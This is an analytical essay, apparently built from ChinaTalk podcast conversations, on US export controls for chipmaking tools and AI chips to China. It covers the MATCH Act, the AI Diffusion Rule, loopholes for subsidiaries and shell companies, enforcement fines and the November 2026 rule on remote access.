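Allen expected the surge to end within a year or two, whatever Washington did. Chinese factories were stockpiling, so purchases in the 49% quarter included machines meant for 2025 to 2027, and ASML reported that its Chinese customers were struggling to install equipment as fast as they bought it. Patel doubted the surge would end that soon, because strategic purchases can continue long after they stop making commercial sense.

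ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Faisal. O'Laughlin had put the share at 46% for the third quarter of 2023. The drop supports Allen's reading, although China's share would also fall if ASML sold more elsewhere. That reading is hardly a defence of the controls, however, because China can still use the machines it stockpiled to make chips.

### The argument for many bans at once

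In the second half of the conversation, which ChinaTalk published later that month, Patel compared chipmaking to a hundred-piece jigsaw puzzle that an eight-year-old can finish with one piece missing but not with fifty. He said Washington was removing a few pieces, and Allen added that it was removing them one at a time.

Patel's example was a machine that makers of flash storage need for etching very deep, narrow holes. Because the US government signalled its ban in advance, China's YMTC bought many of these machines from Lam Research, along with years' worth of spare parts. It then placed new tools beside the foreign ones and compared the data from both. By December 2024, Patel said, YMTC was close to having a domestic replacement, though perhaps not of the same quality.

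According to the general argument, advance notice gives Chinese companies time to stockpile, which keeps their factories running, and a running factory is the best place to test a substitute. If only one tool is missing, China can put its strongest engineers and plenty of money into replacing it. If Washington banned ten technologies on the same day, companies would have smaller stockpiles and would have to divide their engineers among ten problems. Patel called banning many technologies at once a shotgun approach, as opposed to a scalpel.

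Schneider went further, arguing that partial bans gave Chinese companies both a reason to make their own tools and enough foreign equipment to succeed. If America sold China everything, he said, the companies would have no reason to try, and if it sold almost nothing, they might give up and put the money into something like electric-car batteries. Allen compared the policy to a couple who build their house in the middle of the street because they cannot agree on a side.

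Patel's own evidence contradicts the first part of Schneider's claim. He pointed out that the Chinese toolmaker NAURA had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue before October 2022, while Applied Materials and Lam could still sell freely to China. SMIC also developed a 7-nanometre process when TSMC's was available. China was evidently willing to copy things it could buy. This evidence does not refute the case for dividing China's engineers, but that case assumes that China cannot train or hire many more. A broad ban would also give every Chinese toolmaker a captive market, whereas many still have to compete with better foreign machines.

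### What ChinaTalk's guests proposed

Schneider asked whether the incoming Trump administration should replace end-use controls with countrywide ones, restrict equipment for 300-millimetre wafers (the size modern factories use), end servicing and swap 200-page rules for five-page ones. Allen liked the simplicity because it would help companies and allies understand what America wanted. In his written analysis, he concluded that quick, simple and frequently updated controls would work better than a highly refined policy that arrives late.

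Patel thought a ban on 300-millimetre equipment extreme and unlikely, and he proposed narrower measures. He urged Lutnick to ignore lobbyists for the toolmakers, to whom each further year of loopholes was worth more than $5 billion. He suggested moving the limit for processors from 14 to 28 nanometres, which would remove much of the ambiguity about what a tool is for. He also wanted to restrict components such as lenses from the German company Zeiss, so that a Chinese toolmaker would have to reproduce those as well. But he urged care with South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China.

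They also differed over allies. Allen, like Wolf, said controls had to be multilateral. Schneider replied that America did not legally need Dutch or Japanese consent, because their tools depend on American technology, so the Foreign Direct Product Rule could cover them. He blamed the Biden administration for being too polite to use that power. He thought allies who were worried about NATO or American troops in Okinawa might give way to Trump on chipmaking tools.

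### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The main objection to all these proposals is that restrictions create the competitors they are meant to prevent. Researchers at CSET argued that controls push Chinese factories to buy from domestic toolmakers and work with them to develop machines, and that the toolmakers will probably reinvest the revenue in more advanced equipment.

Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that NAURA rose from eighth in the world in 2022 to fifth in 2025, and that the number of Chinese toolmakers in the top 20 rose from one to three. Tom's Hardware reported that AMEC, China's leading maker of etching tools, increased its revenue by 37% in 2025, to $1.74 billion.

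Patel's reply about NAURA's earlier sales is good, and the company's eighth place in 2022 supports it. Allen cited the precedent of solar power, where the United States sold China all the equipment for making panels and China now dominates the industry anyway. That shows selling freely did not keep China dependent, but it is little evidence of whether refusing to sell would have worked. Solar panels are also far easier to make than advanced chips.

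These figures can't show how the controls affected NAURA's growth, because nobody knows how quickly the company would have grown without them. China was subsidising its toolmakers before 2022 and has continued since. Total sales also include tools for older chips, so they are a poor guide to the advanced machines that the controls target.

Memory allows a better test because ChinaTalk published forecasts about it. In *Export Controls and HBM*, the analyst Ray Wang estimated in December 2024 that CXMT would need six to eight years to match HBM3E, the best HBM then available, and longer if the tool restrictions slowed it down. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. Wang was much too pessimistic about China's ability to make the product, but not necessarily about mass production,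 which CXMT planned to start with only 20 to 30% of its output usable, according to Hess's *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (2026).

A later ChinaTalk forecast, Aqib Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* from November 2025, has done better. Zakaria examined which manufacturing steps China could do with its own tools or with uncontrolled foreign ones. He found that Chinese etching and deposition machines, which remove and add material, were probably good enough, and that nobody restricted the machines that bond the memory layers together. He expected DUV lithography to suffice for the memory layers up to HBM4, the generation after HBM3E. He expected CXMT to get stuck at HBM4E, where it would need EUV machines for the memory and better processors from SMIC for the bottom layer of the stack.

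Lithography remains China's weakest point. TrendForce relayed a Reuters report that China had built a prototype EUV machine partly from old ASML components, and that working chips were more likely by 2030 than by the official target of 2028. In August 2026, Senator Banks's office (2026) circulated a report that an unnamed Chinese company had started making immersion DUV machines, the same class as the 1980i. The report did not describe how well the machines work.

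This pattern fits Schneider's belief that controls fail because of their gaps, since China has struggled most with EUV machines, which it cannot buy at all. But they are also the hardest tools to build, so China would probably have struggled with them under any policy.

### The MATCH Act

By mid-2026 the Trump administration had made no substantive change to the tool controls, and Congress was trying to pass its own. The MATCH Act, which members of both houses introduced in April, would write the existing restrictions into law and require the administration to seek matching controls from allies, including a ban on servicing tools in China's advanced factories. If allies did not comply within 150 days, the United States would impose the restrictions itself through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, much as Schneider had suggested in 2024.

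Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported that sponsors dropped some of the bill's restrictions after objections from allies and American companies, but kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines. That restriction would cover the 1980i, which the December 2024 rule had left outside its countrywide limit by setting it at a newer model, the NXT 2000i. Negotiators later softened the servicing ban to let ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the same defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act. As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not held the final vote, which it planned to hold before the holidays.

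Zakaria assessed an earlier version of the bill in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* and thought its limits on servicing could have the largest effect. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff in Chinese factories full-time to calibrate machines and change parts, and some experts told him that the tools would stop working within a year without these staff. Zakaria doubted this because most of the engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories, and domestic or unauthorised suppliers could provide some of the parts. He thought lithography machines would be the hardest to keep running. He concluded that the bill would not be a "silver bullet", but that anyone who considers a maximum lead over China vital should support it.

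McGuire told Schneider in June that the bill was meant to hold allied companies to the rules American ones already follow. Dutch and Japanese companies could still ship to one SMIC site that was closed to US companies, and could sell some DUV machines to all but a few Chinese factories.

European governments object to the method. At a meeting on November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's existing controls had no leaks. His second claim does not address McGuire's complaint, which was about what those controls allow.

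Zakaria recalled that in 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments ordered the companies to continue, and Reagan gave up within months. Zakaria expected less resistance this time because the talks had gone on for years and the bill threatened particular companies' profits rather than Europe's energy supply. He also thought that allies who had put up with Trump's threats over Greenland would accept this too. The European ministers' opposition may still be bargaining, but it makes Schneider's 2024 prediction that allies would give way look optimistic.

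Toolmakers could lose a lot of income. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a JPMorgan estimate of a 10% cut to the company's 2028 revenue. Neither figure shows how much research ASML would cut. Toolmakers prospered after 2022 under controls that let them keep selling, so Patel's sales data cannot show that strict controls are harmless.

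Allen answered that demand for chips would remain even if Chinese factories could not meet it. Someone would still have to make the processors for the next iPhone, and a factory in Taiwan or South Korea would need ASML's machines to do it. His argument may hold for ASML, which has a near monopoly. Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials face more risk because their Chinese customers can turn to NAURA.

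## Worldwide licensing and enforcement

A ban on selling chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can smuggle them in from Malaysia or use them remotely in data centres there. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was one of the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and Patel thought much of it was for Chinese companies.

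On the same episode, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND and fellow at CSIS, described reports of outright smuggling. According to those reports, Nvidia staff visited data centres only once to check that the company's chips were there, and the owners then packed up the chips and shipped them out. Miller asked what share of the chips sold to such countries went on to China, and Goodrich said that nobody knew except perhaps the suppliers.

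### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office. It required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer.

The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy as many chips as they wanted. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy none. Allen explained in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) that officials chose the 18 partly for their record of stopping smugglers, which is why allies such as Israel and Turkey were not among them. They fell into a middle group with most of the world, which companies could supply in three ways:

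- **Small orders:** an order with no more computing power than 1,700 Nvidia H100s went through a much simpler process, though BIS still wanted to be told.
- **Ordinary licences:** larger orders counted towards a national limit of about 50,000 H100s. The limit doubled if the country's government agreed with Washington to separate its AI industry from China's.
- **Verified end users:** companies that met American security standards could go beyond the national limit.

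A verified company from the United States or a partner country needed only one authorisation to build data centres throughout the middle group. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the first group and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. American companies had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Companies from the middle group needed separate approval for each country. All these companies had to account for their chips twice a year and accept inspections.

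BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Heim compared stealing them to stealing chips, because a thief who has the weights does not need the computing power that produced them. The control covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations but exempted those with published weights. According to Heim, no model with published weights had yet exceeded that threshold.

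ChinaTalk's guests mostly defended the rule. Heim pointed out that Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates and could now get one authorisation for many countries. Goodrich thought the limits were generous because any middle-group country could buy more than 44,000 processors, the number in the supercomputer that the United States had just installed to model nuclear weapons.

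Schneider was more doubtful. He said the Biden administration had promised Beijing a "small yard" of narrow security controls but was now restricting a technology that might determine how fast whole economies grew. Miller replied that other countries could still use American AI over the internet. Schneider answered that this let Washington cut off their access, and Heim agreed that it was "weaponized interdependence". Schneider also worried that countries without their own data centres would miss out on know-how. He cited a theory that DeepSeek trained models so efficiently because the hedge fund behind it had run its own servers for 15 years.

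Industry critics warned that buyers would turn to China instead. Goodrich said nobody had found a large data centre outside China that ran on Chinese chips, and that Huawei could not even fill its orders at home. Heim had hardware information for about 260 AI systems and found only two trained on Huawei's Ascend 910. This was good evidence about early 2025, but Heim thought the rule was most likely to fail if officials assumed the situation would last.

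Patel expected Nvidia to lose sales because Western data centres had no room for all the chips it could no longer sell elsewhere. Allen disagreed, noting that Nvidia was sold out and had not warned investors of any loss. The disagreement was never resolved, because BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule. Most companies would have had to comply by May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

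Allen had thought that China hawks in the new administration, such as Marco Rubio, might like the rule. Heim came closer to the outcome when he wondered whether companies were protesting so loudly because they saw a chance to kill it under Trump.

### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad

BIS promised a replacement but did not publish one for 18 months, and the old rule stayed on the books. McGuire explained the result to Schneider in the June 2026 interview prompted by the letter on Claude Fable 5.

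From November 2023, BIS required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the buyer operated. Tencent, for example, could not avoid this requirement by ordering through a Malaysian subsidiary. The AI Diffusion Rule removed this provision for the most powerful chips because the worldwide licence requirement already covered every buyer. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it did not restore the older provision.

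According to McGuire, companies waited for the new rule and eventually read the regulations literally. They could find no explicit ban on selling to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, apart from a general requirement that the government had said it would not enforce. Some told people in the industry that this was a legal way to sell even Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

BIS rejected that reading on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, that the AI Diffusion Rule had only moved it to another part of the regulations, and that the policy of non-enforcement covered only what the rule had added. Citing Reuters, Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026) reports that Nvidia said the guidance did not affect the company because the Commerce Department had already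 told it about the requirement by letter.

BIS has a good case about what it intended, and McGuire agreed that the administration never meant to allow these sales. BIS's case about the text is weaker, because after the change one paragraph required a licence for every destination, but BIS was enforcing it only for some buyers. Exporters without a letter had no clear statement of which buyers were affected until a year later. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers, called this an "ambiguity", which seems fair to both sides.

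Nobody has published a count of the chips sold this way. A supply-chain source told Reuters the number was in the hundreds of thousands, which would be on the scale of Huawei's entire 2025 output. McGuire did not know the number. He thought Nvidia and AMD had almost certainly not used the gap, because both had received binding letters, but the companies that build servers around their chips had not. He wanted Congress to subpoena those companies' records. He considered the gap worse than a policy of approving every licence application, because exporters that believe they need no licence don't report their sales.

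In August 2025, Heim had told Schneider on the podcast that ByteDance was building clusters in Malaysia and could buy whatever chips it wanted there. Under BIS's reading, ByteDance would have needed a licence to buy the chips itself, though it could legally rent them from someone else.

Schneider was willing to blame some of the administration's inaction on its wish to avoid a fight with Beijing. He rejected that excuse here because the United States had got nothing in return, and he called the episode "serious bureaucratic malpractice".

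### Chips made for shell companies

McGuire said the guidance left a second gap open. A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip may try to have TSMC make one by sending the design through a shell company in Singapore or Malaysia. Huawei had already obtained chips from TSMC through an intermediary.

BIS had tried to stop this in January 2025 with its foundry due diligence rule, which it published separately from the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, had to presume that any advanced processor was a restricted AI chip. It needed a licence unless BIS had approved the designer or the foundry could show in one of several other ways that the chip was not restricted.

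Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) stated that the rule remained in effect. McGuire agreed that the administration had never suspended it, but said that the administration's other decisions had left the rule with no practical effect. Both can be true, because if BIS does not require a licence to send an AI chip to Malaysia, it makes little difference whether TSMC presumes that a Malaysian customer's chip is an AI chip. TSMC did not comment to Reuters, and there is no public evidence that anyone used this gap after May 2025.

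### Waiting for proof or acting on suspicion

Allen had offered a broader explanation for such failures in his December 2024 conversation with Patel and Schneider, which Welch and Schneider published. He said BIS used only a law-enforcement approach, not a counterintelligence one. Under a law-enforcement approach, an American accused of spying for China is innocent until a court convicts him, while a counterintelligence approach lets the government take away his security clearance as soon as it suspects him, since by the time it has proof the damage is done.

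Patel's best example is the Huawei chip factories that BIS left off the Entity List, more than half of them by his count, because they could buy most of their machines before there was any proof. Huawei had also given Washington plenty of reason to suspect it, so acting early carried little risk of punishing an innocent company.

TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to study them, discovered Huawei's TSMC-made chips by opening up a Huawei product. The government had not found them itself. Schneider took this as a sign that American agencies could not gather the proof a law-enforcement approach needs. Allen thought they could but were not trying. He said declassified CIA papers from the 1970s and 1980s showed remarkable work on export controls, whereas Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had learned of Huawei's new phone while visiting China in 2023.

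But Huawei was already on the Entity List when TSMC made the chips, and officials could not have acted on suspicions about the intermediary unless they knew it existed. The foundry rule in effect puts Allen's counterintelligence approach into regulation. It deals with unknown intermediaries better than a longer list would, because it makes an unknown designer prove that its chip is harmless.

His analogy also makes acting on suspicion seem less harmful than it is. If BIS lists a factory by mistake, the factory loses its suppliers, American companies lose a customer, and the agencies must agree unanimously to reverse the decision.

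### Fines and BIS's resources

Schneider thought this was easier than officials made it sound. He said in the same conversation that improving schools is hard, but export controls are relatively simple: "write regulations, enforce them with billion-dollar fines", and companies around the world will comply. His model was the Treasury Department, which had imposed large fines for sanctions violations in the 2000s and 2010s.

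BIS is a small agency for this job. Goodrich compared checking the world's data centres, without knowing where they all were, to looking for a needle in a haystack. BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $235 million, including an extra $44 million for enforcement, according to Miller Chevalier. It has asked for $450 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team and add specialised engineers.

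In December 2024, Schneider complained that BIS had imposed no meaningful penalties on large companies and that its investigation of Applied Materials was unresolved. BIS has since penalised several:

| Company | Date | Penalty | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems | July 2025 | $140 million, including criminal penalties | Sold chip-design tools to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology |
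| Applied Materials | February 2026 | About $252 million | Sent chipmaking equipment from South Korea without licences |
| Bosch | June 2026 | About $36 million | Supplied German-made sensors and software to Huawei |

Applied Materials had moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing a customer that BIS had put on the Entity List. Its compliance staff decided that this work made the machines Korean, based on a test that customs officials apply to imports but that is not in the export regulations. The penalty was the second largest in BIS's history and slightly more than the agency's annual budget.

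It was also the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales. At that rate, BIS could impose a billion-dollar fine only on a company that had made $500 million of illegal sales. Schneider's proposal would therefore require either violations on that scale or a change in the law. Fines also do nothing about legal sales, and much of what ChinaTalk's guests complained about was legal. They don't deter a shell company with no assets either, although they may make its suppliers more careful.

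The cases give some support to Schneider's preference for short rules. Applied Materials applied the wrong test, and BIS said Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a new Foreign Direct Product Rule. But simplifying a rule can easily go wrong. The gap for Chinese subsidiaries began when officials simplified a provision they thought redundant.

Enforcement also depends on political decisions, which money and staff cannot make up for. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, which would have made it harder for listed firms to evade them through subsidiaries. Less than two months later, it suspended the rule during trade negotiations with China.

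### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, Chinese companies could legally use chips over the internet that they were not allowed to buy. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Heim noted in January 2025 that even the AI Diffusion Rule did not directly solve this problem, although it would have made verified companies check who their customers were.

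By August 2025, with Nvidia about to resume H20 sales to China, Heim thought it was better to rent chips out than to sell them, and told Schneider that owners often do this with real estate. China would get computing power, and both Nvidia and an American cloud company would earn money. The cloud company could cut off access if a customer turned out to have military links or if relations with Beijing got worse.

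This is a strong argument against selling chips, but it does not show that renting them is safe. A Chinese lab can train a model on rented chips and keep the model after the provider cuts it off. The US government's power to end the rental also depends on the provider. Microsoft would probably obey an American order, but a small data-centre company in Southeast Asia might hide who its customers are. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips, according to McQue (2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

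### The November 2026 rule

A BIS rule that Schneider discussed on November 16, 2026, restricted such rentals when it took effect three days later. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

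BIS set the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores 15,830, so about 760 of them reach it. DeepSeek's V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score. A rented cluster little more than a third of that size would now need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a large cluster between buildings. The rule also applies if the owner starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

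The rule also does much of what McGuire asked for in June. He argued for requiring licences in the countries that smugglers used, and thought Beijing could hardly object to a crackdown on something already illegal. BIS now requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to clear chips from designers in countries that face a licence requirement, which covers McGuire's example of a Malaysian shell company. A shell company in a country without that requirement may still face looser checks.

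BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, including the national limits and the control on model weights. It kept a simpler version of the rule's preference for American operators over local ones. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence, provided the exporter files reports.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years". The rule has two obvious weak points. As an end-use control, it depends on what the supplier knows, and Allen had found that Chinese chipmakers used shell companies to get around similar controls on tools. It also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies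 use (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). ByteDance has a huge legitimate need for such systems, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether it is using a rented chip to recommend videos or to train a language model.

The rule's authorship also reflects on BIS's standing. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's outlet, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Schneider had wanted BIS to behave more like the Treasury, but presumably did not want the Treasury to do BIS's work.

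Two bills in Congress address the same problems. The Remote Access Security Act would put controls on cloud access into law, so that a later administration could not drop them as easily as this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where chips are. Heim had described one method, timing how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur reaches a chip and returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. Unlike Nvidia's single visit, this check could run every day.

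Miller thought talk of the Chip Security Act had added to Chinese fears of hidden controls in the H20, so the measure might also deter legitimate buyers. McGuire expected both bills to have real effects, but smaller ones than the MATCH Act or the AI Overwatch Act. In June 2026 he named them among the bills that might be added to the annual defence bill. As of December 5, Congress had not held its final vote on the defence bill.
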